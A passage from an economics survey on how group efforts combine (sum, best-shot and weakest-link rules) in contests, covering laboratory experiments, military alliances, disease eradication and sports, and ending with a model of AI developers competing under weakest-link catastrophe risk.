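Varian also asks how the law could bring about the best level of effort from each person. Under the sum rule, it can make the person who can prevent failure most cheaply pay for everyone's losses. The others then have no reason to make an effort, but their effort isn't needed. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's effort is necessary, and fully compensating victims would remove their reason to take care. Varian therefore proposes a standard of due care. If the system fails, only those who fell short of the standard pay for the others' losses.

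In the example, the standard would be an effort of 11. A person who values the system at 30 and falls short of the standard has 90 at stake instead of 30, which is enough reason to meet it. Because each person also knows what to expect of the other, the standard deals with low expectations as well as low valuations. The medieval dyke laws worked in much the same way, with harsher penalties. Such a rule works only if a court can establish, after the failure, how much effort each person made, and if the culprit can afford to pay.

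### Visible defences

The contests in this section assume that each side chooses without seeing what the other has done. Kovenock and Roberson defend this assumption for computer networks, transport and borders, where a defender can hide his forces or move them at random, but it is less plausible for a wall, which can't be hidden or moved. *Managing asymmetric conflict* (2006) studies weak challengers, such as guerrillas, who win by moving second. They attack in ways that a government or dominant firm hasn't prepared for, because its past investments have locked it in.

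Visible defences can be as good for the defender as hidden ones. Suppose the defender of the three targets values winning at 360, the attacker values it at 60, and luck plays no part. If the defender hides his forces, he spends 90 on average, the attacker strikes half the time, and half of those attacks succeed. If he visibly puts 60 at every target, he spends 180, but no attack is worth making. His payoff is 180 either way, while the chance of a successful attack falls from 25% to zero. For a defender who values winning at only 60, deterrence isn't worth spending 180. With visible forces he does best to have none and always loses, whereas with hidden forces he would win one time in six.

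For the same reason, Chowdhury and Topolyan are wrong to suggest that their equilibria for contests without luck would still hold if the groups moved in turn, unless the second group can't see the first group's effort. An attacker who saw a defensive effort of 10 would make a slightly larger one.

It can help if defenders choose their effort in turn. Varian points out that under the weakest-link rule, the first mover knows that the next person will match his effort, up to the level that person prefers. Low expectations therefore no longer give the first mover a reason to settle for less than the best equilibrium. Under the sum rule, however, moving first may let a keen person leave the work to a less keen one, which can only lower reliability.

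### Unknown enemies

Chowdhury and Topolyan also assume that everyone knows how much everyone else values winning. The defence may lose little by not knowing the attacker's valuation. Suppose all the defenders value winning at 60, and the attacker is equally likely to value it at 15 or 60, but only he knows which. In the best equilibrium for the defence, each defender makes an effort of 11 and the defence wins 64% of the time on average, compared with 65% if the defenders knew the attacker's valuation. Uncertainty about fellow defenders is more damaging, because each defender holds back in case another makes less effort.

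A defender may be the only one who knows which of his targets are most vulnerable. He would like to protect those, but if the attacker can see the protection, it shows the attacker where to strike. Kovenock and Roberson describe work on this problem by Robert Powell, a political scientist. In an earlier version of *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2010) left unknown valuations for later work.

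### Losses that aren't fatal

The most important assumption is that one loss is as bad as losing everything. Arce and colleagues justify it in two ways. Some systems, such as baggage transfer between airlines, are built that way. On their account, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that an airline in Malta had screened first, so careful screening elsewhere didn't protect the passengers. In other cases the targets have no physical connection, but voters judge a government by whether it stops every attack.

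The second ground is weaker. Arce and colleagues cite evidence that a terrorist attack makes a change of cabinet more likely, and more so the more severe the attack. If severity matters, a government benefits from limiting the damage, and a second loss can still make things worse. They also mention models of infrastructure that keeps working, though less well, after a successful attack.

Much of the attacker's advantage disappears if losing one front doesn't mean losing everything. Clark and Konrad's contest has three fronts, and each side values overall victory at 60. If each front were instead worth 20 to whoever won it, each side would make an effort of 5 on every front, and the defender would hold half of them on average, for a payoff of 15. He would get the same payoff from a single front worth 60, or if the 60 were divided among a hundred fronts. When one loss is fatal, a second front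 is enough to reduce his payoff to zero.

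## What laboratory experiments found

Economists have tested many of these predictions by paying students to play the games. In a laboratory they can set the aggregation rule, tell everyone the valuations and record each person's effort. Outside the laboratory, Sheremeta points out, researchers usually see only performance, which also depends on ability and luck.

### Contributing without a rival group

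Harrison and Hirshleifer suggested that people free-ride on public goods much less than theory predicts because real public goods don't always follow the sum rule. In their experiments, the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules when players contributed in turn, but moved only partway towards the theoretical ideal when players contributed simultaneously.

Taking turns removes much of the guesswork. Under the best-shot rule, for example, the second player can see whether the first has already done the job, while players who choose at the same time may both do it. Sheremeta reports that players in Harrison and Hirshleifer's best-shot game spent four times the predicted amount.

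A year later, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, published what became the standard experiment on the weakest-link rule. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University played a game in which each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student's pay for the round was

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

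Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. Any common effort is an equilibrium, as on Hirshleifer's island, but here everyone wanted the whole group to choose 7.

The large groups failed to reach the best outcome, in which everyone chooses the highest effort, 7. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% were choosing the lowest effort, 1. The researchers then made effort free, and 84% of students chose 7 immediately, rising to 96% by the fifth round, so they clearly understood what was good for the group. When effort cost money again, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

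Even 96% is not very high under this rule, because if the other 4% were scattered at random, a group of 15 would include somebody below 7 nearly half the time.

Pairs of students playing for the same payoffs did much better. When partners stayed together, 90% of students reached 7 within seven rounds. Efforts showed no clear trend when the researchers changed the pairs every round.

Group size matters so much because a student in a larger group must be surer of each of the others before it makes sense to choose a high number. Suppose he expects each of them to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays better on average only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50%. He therefore needs to be just over 50% sure of a single partner, but more than 95% sure of each of 15 others who choose independently.

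Crawford explains why effort kept falling. Students who expect the others to do roughly what they did last time do best by matching the previous round's lowest effort. A single low choice therefore lowers everyone's effort in a large group, but when students play in changing pairs, it affects only one partner at a time.

The same researchers ran a similar game in which pay depended on the group's median effort. Groups of nine almost always settled on their first-round median within ten rounds, whether it was high or low. Large groups can therefore coordinate without talking, and the collapse to the bottom seems to happen only when one person can set the result.

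### The three rules in a contest

Sheremeta tested all three rules in lottery contests between groups of three. The participants were 108 undergraduates at Purdue University, with two sessions of 18 for each rule. They played 30 rounds in which the members of both groups valued the prize at 60, 30 and 30, and another 30 in which the two groups' valuations differed. A computer reshuffled groups and roles before every round, so each student was sometimes the strong member and sometimes a weak one.

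In each round, students received 60 francs, worth $1.20, and decided how many to spend on their group's effort. They kept the rest whether their group won or lost. Sheremeta paid them for five randomly chosen rounds out of each 30, and they earned $21 on average for about 70 minutes. The table shows the results for equal groups. Its predictions for the best-shot and weakest-link rules come from the equilibrium that Sheremeta considers best for the group.

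| Rule | Strong member, predicted | Strong member, actual | Weak member, predicted | Weak member, actual | Group effort, predicted | Group effort, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 18.9 | 0 | 10.8 | 15 | 40.5 |
| Best-shot | 15 | 15.2 | 0 | 4.7 | 15 | 19.9 |
| Weakest-link | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 4.8 |

In the laboratory, a group's effort under the sum rule was more than eight times its effort under the weakest-link rule, although in theory it should be twice as high.

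Under the sum rule, total effort was nearly three times the prediction, mostly because weak members, who were predicted to contribute nothing, made efforts above zero about 70% of the time. When both groups' totals are 40.5, another unit of effort costs a weak member 1 and is worth only about 0.19 to him. Weak members' expected payoff was 4.2 instead of the predicted 15. The strong members learned to some extent, and their effort was close to the prediction in the second half of the rounds.

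Sheremeta rules out risk-seeking and a dislike of unequal payoffs as explanations. Most of the students were averse to risk, which he says should have made them spend less, and everyone has the same expected payoff in the predicted equilibrium. He says students may enjoy winning for its own sake, or spend freely because the experimenter has just given them the money, but he thinks the most likely explanation is that they identified with their group.

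Loyalty can't be the whole explanation. A group that cared only about its members' combined payoff would have put in an effort of 30 against a rival that did the same, and these groups put in a third more. People also overspend in contests between single players, who have no teammates to be loyal to. The result is also evidence that Harrison and Hirshleifer's suggestion doesn't fully solve their puzzle, because these students knew the sum rule applied and still free-rode much less than predicted.

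In a more recent experiment by Bhattacharya and Rampal (2024), reported in *Contests within and between groups*, members of each group competed with each other before the two groups competed. If a group won, the winner of its internal contest received a larger reward than the losers. In theory, the losers should be discouraged and do less than the winner in the second contest. The results fitted the theory's general predictions, but the losers, who had less to gain, again contributed more of the group's effort than predicted.

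Sheremeta's students followed the theory better under the best-shot rule. Weak members made an effort only 28% of the time, and the strong member made the group's highest effort in about three quarters of cases. Sheremeta thinks the difference in valuations helped, because everyone could expect the strong member to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer's players were alike, so they had no such clue. Still, Sheremeta's strong members made no effort 26% of the time, compared with 12% under the sum rule. He suggests that some of them were leaving the work to a weak teammate, as in the perverse equilibria.

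Under the weakest-link rule, a group's strength depends on its lowest effort, which averaged only 4.8, below the predicted 7.5. Sheremeta treats the average efforts of 7.0 and 7.7 as a success for the prediction, but nearly half of the individual efforts differed from their group's lowest, and a third of all effort was wasted. The most common efforts were around 5. Differences within groups shrank with practice, so the students were learning to match each other, but at a level below the best equilibrium.

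This is much better than the collapse in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups. Sheremeta concludes that a rival group can solve the coordination problem, but his experiment alone can't establish this, because every treatment included a rival and his groups had three members, while van Huyck's had 14 to 16.

### The good manager and the good workers

In the other 30 rounds, a group with valuations of 90, 15 and 15 faced another with valuations of 60, 30 and 30. Sheremeta describes the first group as having a well-motivated manager and the second as having better-motivated workers.

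| Rule | Chance of the 90, 15, 15 group, predicted | Contests it won | Its group effort | Group effort of the 60, 30, 30 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60% | 41% | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Best-shot | 60% | 56% | 34.3 | 24.5 |
| Weakest-link | 33% | 42% | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The theory predicted the right winner under the best-shot and weakest-link rules but the wrong one under the sum rule. Under the sum rule, the member with a valuation of 90 made more effort than his counterpart in the other group, 25.0 against 19.1. But the contests were decided by the two pairs of members with lower valuations, who the theory predicted would contribute nothing. Members with valuations of 30 contributed 12.0 each, and those with valuations of 15 contributed 7.2 each.

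The reversal is smaller than it looks from the share of wins. Average efforts of 39.5 and 43.1 would give the first group about a 48% chance of winning, so some of its losses were probably bad luck in the draws. Sheremeta's statistical test compares wins, which depend on luck as well as effort, so it is safer to conclude only that the strong manager's predicted advantage disappeared.

Sheremeta advises firms to give the manager a large bonus if only the best performance counts, and to spread bonuses more evenly under the weakest-link and sum rules. This advice agrees with the theory for the weakest-link rule. For the sum rule, it depends on weak members being willing to work for less than their effort costs them, and that willingness might not last beyond an hour-long experiment.

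### Whether a rival improves coordination

Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, made the comparison that Sheremeta's design lacks. They used van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs with students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, who played in fixed groups of seven for ten rounds. In one treatment, two groups competed, and the group with the higher minimum effort received its normal payoffs while the other received nothing. If the groups tied, everyone received half their normal payoffs.

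Two control treatments had no competition. In one of them, students also learned the other group's lowest effort, to test whether the comparison alone raised their effort. Bornstein and colleagues later added a milder contest, in which both groups received their normal pay and each member of the winning group got a bonus of 100 pesetas.

| Treatment | Average effort, all rounds | Average effort, last round | Average lowest effort, last round |
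|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Bonus for the winner | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| No competition | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| No competition, other group's result known | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Average effort started at about 5.6 in every treatment. Without competition, it fell by more than half, and knowing the other group's result made no difference. Competition for the whole prize stopped the fall. The evidence for the bonus is weaker. The bonus appears to have raised average effort, but its effect on the lowest effort could easily be due to chance.

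Results varied widely between groups. The individual choices printed with the paper show that three of the twelve groups competing for the whole prize ended with everyone choosing 7, while three others ended with a minimum of 1. In one of the groups that ended at 1, a student who had chosen 7 in all nine previous rounds chose 1 in the last. The printed choices also give slightly lower average minimums than the paper's text does, 3.8 instead of 4.1 with competition and 1.7 instead of 2.2 in the first control.

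Part of the improvement may come from Bornstein and colleagues' payment rule. A losing group earned nothing whatever effort its members made, so raising effort after a defeat cost them little if they expected to lose again. The group's minimum effort rose after 51% of defeats and 23% of victories. Competition also took away the safe option, because a student who chose 1 was sure of 70 points only when his group had no rival. In Sheremeta's contest, by contrast, losers paid for their effort, and a student could still keep his 60 francs by making no effort.

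More effort didn't make the students earn more. In one session, both groups reached 7 and stayed there for the last three rounds, tying each time. Each student earned 65 points a round, less than the 70 he would have earned with no rival group if everyone had chosen 1. Bornstein and colleagues recommend more competition in places such as European universities, which makes sense if the effort benefits outsiders, but less so if the groups are only fighting over a prize.

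### Whether talking helps

Talking before the game often lets groups without a rival reach the best equilibrium, but it has a different effect when there is a rival. *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2015) reviews several experiments without rivals, including one in which messages with very little content were enough for groups to reach that equilibrium.

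*Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* (Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang, 2012) studied weakest-link lottery contests between groups of three Purdue students. Winning was worth 60 to each student. Each group kept the same members and opponent for 30 rounds. In some sessions, teammates could message each other for a minute before each round. A later experiment added contests in which only one group's members could do so.

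In theory, any common effort from 0 to 15 can be an equilibrium. The table gives the averages for each kind of group.

| Group | Average effort | Lowest effort in the group | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, with a silent rival | 11.2 | 8.3 | 18.8 |
| Silent, with a talking rival | 11.3 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| Talking, with a silent rival | 14.0 | 13.6 | 22.7 |
| Talking, with a talking rival | 20.1 | 18.9 | 9.9 |

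Groups that could talk wasted less effort and raised their minimum effort. When their rival could not talk, these groups put in almost exactly the effort that theory recommends, which is about 14.2 against a rival's effort of 8.9.

When both groups talked among themselves, their effort rose above 15, the highest equilibrium level, and their payoffs fell by nearly half compared with contests without communication. Teammates reached an agreement in most conversations and also urged each other to compete. In this experiment, talking fixed the coordination failure within each group, but that failure had been keeping both groups' payoffs higher. The earlier study also let members of opposing groups talk to each other, which made the competition less destructive and raised payoffs.

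Students still wanted to talk. In another treatment, they played ten rounds without chat and then voted on whether to open a chat channel for their own group. Opening it required a unanimous vote. Of 72 students, 65 voted in favour, and 68 did so in a second vote ten rounds later.

The choice resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by choosing an option that leaves both worse off if both choose it. A group that doesn't communicate does badly against a rival that does, so it has little to gain by giving up communication alone. Cason and colleagues doubt that strategic reasoning explains so many votes to communicate, and suggest that people simply like to do it.

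Whether better coordination is desirable depends on what the effort achieves. Cason and colleagues note that communication also raised effort in an experiment by Sutter and Strassmair, but there the extra effort increased payoffs.

### Attackers who needed one success

*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* also reports a laboratory test of the contest in which an attacker needs only one success. In the test, 96 Purdue students played in pairs, with one attacking four targets and the other defending them. The instructions used neutral words, such as "boxes" for the targets. The defender valued holding all four at 200, and the attacker valued winning at least one at 40 in some rounds and 80 in others. Each student played both roles and faced a new opponent every round.

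Some sessions used the lottery formula at each target, under which the attacker should in theory strike all four. Others used the auction formula, under which the larger force always wins and the attacker should in theory strike at most one.

In the experiment, attackers often concentrated on a single target under both formulas. According to the 2010 working paper, they did so more than 80% of the time under the auction formula, as predicted, and almost 45% of the time under the lottery formula. According to the 2018 version, attackers under the lottery formula struck at most one target more than half the time, and all four less than a quarter of the time. The "more than half" figure is probably higher than the 2010 one because it also counts rounds in which the attacker struck nothing.

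Under the lottery formula, the habit of striking only one target would be a mistake against a defender who followed the theory. When the attacker values winning at 40, that defender puts 16.1 on each target. An attacker who puts 3.2 on each target wins 52% of the time and has an expected payoff of 7.9. If he strikes only one target, his best choice is to put 9.3 on it, and he then wins 37% of the time and has an expected payoff of 5.4.

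The researchers suggest that attackers put everything into one attack because they relied on a simple rule of thumb that one success is enough. This rule happens to work under the auction formula but not under the lottery formula. If attackers did rely on it, their apparent skill under the auction formula may not reflect any understanding of that formula.

The defenders followed the theory more closely under the auction formula, where they tended to protect all the targets. Under the lottery formula, their spending varied over the whole range. Both sides spent more than predicted on average, as people usually do in contest experiments. But they responded to the stakes in the predicted direction. When the attacker had more to gain, he spent more and won more often, and the defender spent less.

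### From students to states and firms

The most obvious objection to these experiments is that the stakes were tiny. A participant in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment could earn between about $6 and $35 in two hours, and students in Bornstein and colleagues' first three treatments earned about $9. Nobody risked bankruptcy or war. People may think harder when more is at stake, and organisations can pay experts to advise them.

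Larger stakes wouldn't necessarily prevent the collapse in the minimum-effort game, though. A student who expects the others to all choose 7 or all choose 1 should choose 7 if the chance that they all choose 7 is greater than b/a, where b is the cost of a unit of effort and a is the benefit of raising the group's minimum by one. In the experiment this ratio was one half. Multiplying all the payments by a million would leave it unchanged, and a player who feared large losses would want a chance higher than one half before choosing 7.

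A benefit that is large compared with the cost would help. If a were 100 times b, a member of a group of 16 would need to be about 74% sure of each of the others instead of 95%. In the extreme case, where effort was free, almost everyone chose 7. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how a group of states would protect themselves against a disaster if protection is expensive relative to the harm it prevents.

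The students in that game were also identical. Their groups failed because members expected too little of each other, not because any of them cared too little. States and firms may have both problems. In Sheremeta's contests, some members did care less than others, but everyone knew exactly how much each member cared, whereas a government negotiating with others has to guess how much they care.

Students could also read in their instructions how their efforts would combine and what each result would pay. Real groups may not know how much effort is enough, which can make cooperation harder. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* describes work by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg on public goods that follow the sum rule but require a minimum total, as might be needed to avoid a climate tipping point. Knowing the threshold helps people coordinate, but uncertainty about it substantially reduces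 their chances of success.

In other ways, the laboratory makes cooperation harder than it has to be. The students in the minimum-effort game couldn't talk, sign contracts, inspect each other's work, or pay or punish anyone. States and firms can do at least some of these things. They can also send negotiators who have known each other for years, whereas Sheremeta's students had new, anonymous teammates every round.

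The experiments are better evidence of how the rule and the size of the group change behaviour than of how much effort people will make. Three students whose efforts added up made 2.7 times the effort that theory predicts, but there is no evidence that three firms would do the same. However, the same kind of people, playing for similar payoffs, behaved very differently when only the rule or the size of the group changed. The minimum-effort game also shows that people who all want the same outcome don't always reach it.

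The evidence on attackers and defenders is more limited. In that experiment one person guarded all four targets and had no teammates who might be careless, so it is weak evidence about Chowdhury and Topolyan's contests, where several defenders must each hold their own part. It is also doubtful whether attackers outside the laboratory would concentrate on one target as those in the experiment did, since they may have longer to probe for weaknesses and more to gain from learning which tactics work.

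## What alliances, disease campaigns and sports teams show

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer a group's aggregation rule from what its members did and how the group fared. Military alliances are a natural case to study because governments publish their defence budgets and every ally benefits when the alliance deters an attack.

The rules predict different reactions to an ally's spending. Suppose a country values its safety at 60, and an alliance with effort X keeps its members safe with probability X/(X + 15), as in the earlier example of two people looking after a computer system. The country has one partner and takes the partner's spending as given. The table shows the country's best level of spending, using the size-neutral formula for the two weaker-link rows.

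| Rule | Best spending if the partner spends 4 | Best spending if the partner spends 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | 15 | 0 |
| Sum | 11 | 6 |
| Weaker-link, γ = ½ | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Weaker-link, γ = −1 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Weakest-link | 4 | 9 |

Under the sum rule, the country cuts its spending by one unit for each unit its partner adds. Under the best-shot rule, the partner's spending has no effect until it reaches a certain level, at which point the country stops spending altogether. Under the weakest-link rule, the country matches its partner's spending up to the level it prefers.

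### Four alliances

Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994), in *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, devised a statistical procedure for choosing between the best-shot and weakest-link rules, and contrasted both with adding up the allies' spending or manpower. They applied it to the Triple Alliance (Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy) and the Triple Entente (France, Russia and Britain) from 1880 to 1914, the Warsaw Pact from 1963 to 1987, and NATO from 1961 to 1987. They started from the joint product model, in which a country's forces provide some benefits to the whole alliance and others only to the country itself. For example, a French regiment in Algeria did more for France than for Russia.

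An earlier study, *The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880-1914* (1990), used the same model and found that countries treated their allies' military effort more as a complement to their own than as a substitute, with several cases of free-riding. That is the direction of response in the bottom two rows of the table. But it is weak evidence for a weakest-link or strongly complementary rule, because at least two other things produce the same pattern.

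A common threat can make allies' spending rise together. If Germany builds battleships, Britain and France may both spend more, even if neither pays any attention to the other's budget. The joint product model provides a second explanation. *NATO's Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* (2023) explains in its review of the literature that an ally may respond to its partners' spending by raising its own if the private and shared benefits of defence complement each other strongly enough. This can happen even when the alliance's strength is just the sum of its members' forces.

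The pre-war cases are harder still to interpret. The Triple Alliance dates from 1882, but Britain and Russia didn't settle their colonial quarrels until 1907, so the three members of the Entente were not on the same side for most of the period. Italy stayed neutral when war broke out in 1914 and joined the other side a year later, so its earlier budgets don't show whether its allies could count on it. The Soviet Union had a large say in its Warsaw Pact allies' military plans, so their spending is doubtful evidence of what they would have chosen for themselves.

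### NATO's change of strategy

The best evidence that an alliance's rule can change comes from NATO. In *The role of aggregation technologies in the provision of supranational public goods*, Dutheil de La Rochère, Josselin and Rocaboy (2010) studied the years from 1955 to 2006 and found that the best-shot rule fitted the alliance until 1970 and the sum rule afterwards. They also found that the allies behaved more strategically after 1990.

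The timing fits NATO's change in strategy. In its early years, the alliance relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. The American arsenal provided most of the deterrence, and a second arsenal added little. In 1967 NATO adopted a strategy of flexible response, which called for enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack. Unlike nuclear arsenals, Dutch and German divisions add to each other's strength.

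The finding also fits older evidence on who paid. In 1966 Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found that NATO's larger members carried a disproportionate share of the burden, and according to *NATO's Approach to Multi-Domain Operations*, this pattern faded in the second half of the 1960s. But a heavy American share would not distinguish the two rules, because Baik showed that in contests the member with the most at stake may do all the work under the sum rule too. Researchers therefore have to rely on how the smaller allies' budgets moved, and 52 years of annual budgets is not much data for estimating both the rule and when it changed.

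President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan announced in 1983 to shoot down Soviet missiles, offered a second test. A working American shield over the whole alliance would have been a best-shot good, so some economists expected the rule to change back. The same review describes later work by Dutheil de La Rochère and Rocaboy that found no such change. This is not very surprising, since the United States never built the shield, so its allies could not rely on it.

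The evidence for more recent decades conflicts. Some studies in the review found that members of NATO and the European Union raised their military spending when fellow members did, while other studies found that NATO members have been free-riding since 2014. The missions changed over this period, from defending territory to peacekeeping and operations far from home, and the studies use different years and measures, so there may be no single rule for NATO.

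*NATO's Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* assigns a rule to each kind of warfare. On land, at sea and in the air, the size of the forces matters, so the sum rule may fit. In cyberspace, losing one point can bring down a whole network, which suggests the weakest-link rule. Satellites are expensive, but allies can easily share the observations they provide, which suggests the best-shot rule. These are reasoned judgements, and nobody has estimated them from data.

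The article then argues that the different kinds of force complement each other, so one ally's build-up will motivate the rest and make burden-sharing fairer. In the table above, this seems to depend on how strong the complementarity is. When its partner spends more, the country spends more if γ is −1 but less if γ is ½. In the second case, the partner's extra effort makes the country's own effort more productive but also makes the alliance safer, and the second effect is larger.

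The choice of rule matters for policy even where the statistics can't settle which rule applies. Sandler (2006), in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, reviewed applications to alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and showed that different rules can have very different policy implications. For example, if several states must all refuse to sell a weapon component, a strict state gains little by becoming stricter while a lax one goes on selling. If they are paying for a shared missile defence, one rich and worried state may be enough. Most research on alliances nevertheless assumes the sum rule, so many findings about free-riding depend on that assumption being correct.

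### Smallpox

The rule is clearer for disease campaigns, because biology largely determines it. Eradicating a disease means ending its natural transmission everywhere, so a campaign has not succeeded while the disease persists in even one country, however well the others have done.

The last naturally occurring case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, ten years after the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign, and in 1980 the WHO declared the disease eradicated. The poorest countries had help from the Soviet Union, which donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States, which supplied money and experts. Both had already got rid of the disease at home but still had to guard against its return. Eradication let every country stop vaccinating, which saved far more money than it cost to help the last infected countries.

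The invention of the smallpox vaccine followed the best-shot rule. Edward Jenner needed to show only once, in 1796, that cowpox protected people against smallpox, and other countries could then copy the method. Manufacturing came closer to the sum rule, since a dose from one factory could replace a dose from another. Ending transmission followed the weakest-link rule because it depended on the last infected country. A country could therefore be indispensable at one stage of the campaign and almost irrelevant at another.

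The campaign then entered one more weakest-link stage, because any laboratory that kept the virus could undo the whole effort. In 1978, a year after the case in Somalia, Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in a building that housed a research laboratory, and died. Governments responded partly by reducing the number of laboratories that held the virus. Laboratories destroyed their stocks or handed them over until only two, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially had any.

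Even the best-shot stage was only partly best-shot, because the two polio vaccines do different jobs. Jonas Salk's injected vaccine, which came into use in 1955, prevents paralysis and can't cause polio. Albert Sabin's later oral vaccine is cheap, needs no trained nurse and is better at stopping the virus from spreading through the gut, which made it the main tool of the eradication campaign. Under a strict best-shot rule, Sabin's vaccine would have been worth only its margin of superiority over Salk's.

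### Polio

When governments launched that campaign in 1988, polio was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year in more than 125 countries. By 2021, wild poliovirus cases had fallen to six. They rose to 99 in 2024, with 74 in Pakistan and 25 in Afghanistan, the only two countries that had never interrupted transmission. Cases then fell by more than half in 2025. The virus has been hardest to eliminate in southern Afghanistan, where the authorities have restricted house-to-house vaccination, and in parts of Pakistan such as southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, where violence and boycotts keep vaccinators from reaching children.

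A gap in vaccination in one region can set back a disease campaign in many countries. In 2003, several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination after rumours that the vaccine was a plot to sterilise girls, and Kano did not resume until the following year. The virus spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of it, including Indonesia, which had not had a case for a decade.

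But the virus did not cause outbreaks everywhere it could travel. A country with high vaccination rates can import it without many people falling ill, much as Brooks's islander can stay dry behind his own wall. However, the country can't make it safe to stop vaccinating through its own efforts alone. The weakest-link rule therefore applies much more strictly to eradication than to protection.

The same distinction appears inside a country. Vaccinations add up within a district, but the country is free of a virus only if every district is. Suppose that one infected person would infect six others if nobody were immune, that vaccination always works and that people mix only within their own district. The virus dies out in a district if more than five people in six (83%) are vaccinated, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case. If nine equally large districts reach 95% and the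 tenth reaches 40%, the national average is 89.5%, which is above the threshold, but each case in the tenth district at first leads to 3.6 others.

Outsiders have tried to solve polio's weakest-link problem as the theory recommends, by paying for vaccination where governments have the least money or interest. This assumes that the weakest link is poor or unwilling. A larger budget may not help where health workers can't safely enter a village.

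The oral polio vaccine also created another weakest-link problem. It contains a weakened live virus, which can circulate and become dangerous again where too few people are immune. In 2016 about 150 countries stopped using the type 2 component within a few weeks of each other, because any country that continued could have started outbreaks in those that had stopped. The switch went largely to plan, yet outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus grew in the following years and paralysed more than a thousand people in 2020. Too many places had low immunity before the switch, and stopping on schedule couldn't make up for that.

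These campaigns are limited evidence of how groups behave. Health officials chose smallpox partly because it had no animal host and its rash made cases easy to find. The WHO's malaria eradication campaign, begun in 1955, failed. Studying only the successes would make weakest-link cooperation look easier than it is. Effort is also hard to observe. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so 99 paralytic cases may represent some 20,000 infections. A district that reports high coverage may have missed children or falsified its records.

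### Best and worst players

Sport seems to offer cleaner data, with written rules and thousands of results, but a scoring rule, which combines results, needn't match the aggregation rule, which combines efforts. In a team time trial, cyclists from one team ride together against the clock. At the 2019 Tour de France, a team's time was that of its fourth rider to finish out of eight, so the slower half could exhaust themselves and drop back. In 2023, Paris–Nice, a week-long French race, used the first rider's time instead. That is a best-shot scoring rule, but the leader's time still depends on how hard his teammates worked before they dropped back, because a cyclist saves a great deal of energy by riding behind others.

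In most team sports, the rules don't specify how players' contributions combine, so researchers have to estimate it. Chris Anderson and David Sally argued in their 2013 book *The Numbers Game* that football is a weak-link sport, in which a club gains more by improving its worst regular player than by improving its best. The argument is plausible because football matches have few goals and one defender's mistake can give one away. But it is hard to prove, because a rich club's worst player is usually better than a poor club's, and his quality may partly reflect the club's coaching, reserve players and money. Managers also choose whom to play and can shield a weak player from difficult tasks.

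Estimates of how top players affect a basketball team can depend heavily on the statistical method. In 2014, Roderick Swaab and colleagues reported in *Psychological Science* that adding top players helped professional basketball teams up to a point, then made them worse because the stars coordinated badly. They found no decline in baseball, where players depend less on one another. In a 2021 reanalysis of the basketball data, published in the same journal, more talent continued to help, though by less and less. Diminishing returns are compatible with several aggregation rules, but a decline would fit none of the three pure rules, because under them a better player never weakens a team whose effort stays the same.

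Eric Gould and Eyal Winter came closer to testing the theory in a 2009 article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, because they studied how players respond to their teammates. Their data covered American professional baseball players from 1970 to 2003. A hit is worth more if the next batters also hit well, so batters' efforts should complement each other. Good pitching, which stops the other team from scoring, can substitute for good batting. As this predicts, they found that a player batted better when his teammates batted well and worse when his team's pitchers were good.

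A baseball team thus seems to combine complements and substitutes in the same game. The main difficulty is that teammates share a stadium. A small stadium improves every batter's statistics and worsens the pitchers', which would produce the same two correlations without anyone changing his effort, so the result depends on how well the statistics adjust for the stadium. Batting averages, like allies' budgets, also measure effort only indirectly. A player may hit better because he tries harder, or because opposing pitchers have to throw him easier balls when another good batter is up next.

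## Models in which the least careful AI developer sets the risk

Researchers tried to infer an aggregation rule from NATO's budgets. There are no records of AI catastrophes from which to infer one, so economists have assumed a rule and worked out how AI developers would behave under it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes the weakest-link rule, so the least restrained developer determines the chance of a catastrophe that would harm all of them. The developers in the model are also competing for a prize, and tight limits put a developer at a disadvantage by making its system weaker.

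### Why everyone ends up equally lax

Let xᵢ be how loosely developer i restricts its system, and let X be the loosest level that any of the n developers chooses. The chance of a catastrophe, F(X), depends only on X. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete in a lottery contest in which looser systems are stronger. A catastrophe costs each developer 1, and winning is worth vᵢ on the same scale. A developer with a valuation of 1 would just accept an even gamble between the prize and a catastrophe instead of surviving with no prize. Developer i's expected payoff is

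[1 − F(X)] · vᵢ · xᵢ/(x₁ + … + xₙ) − F(X)

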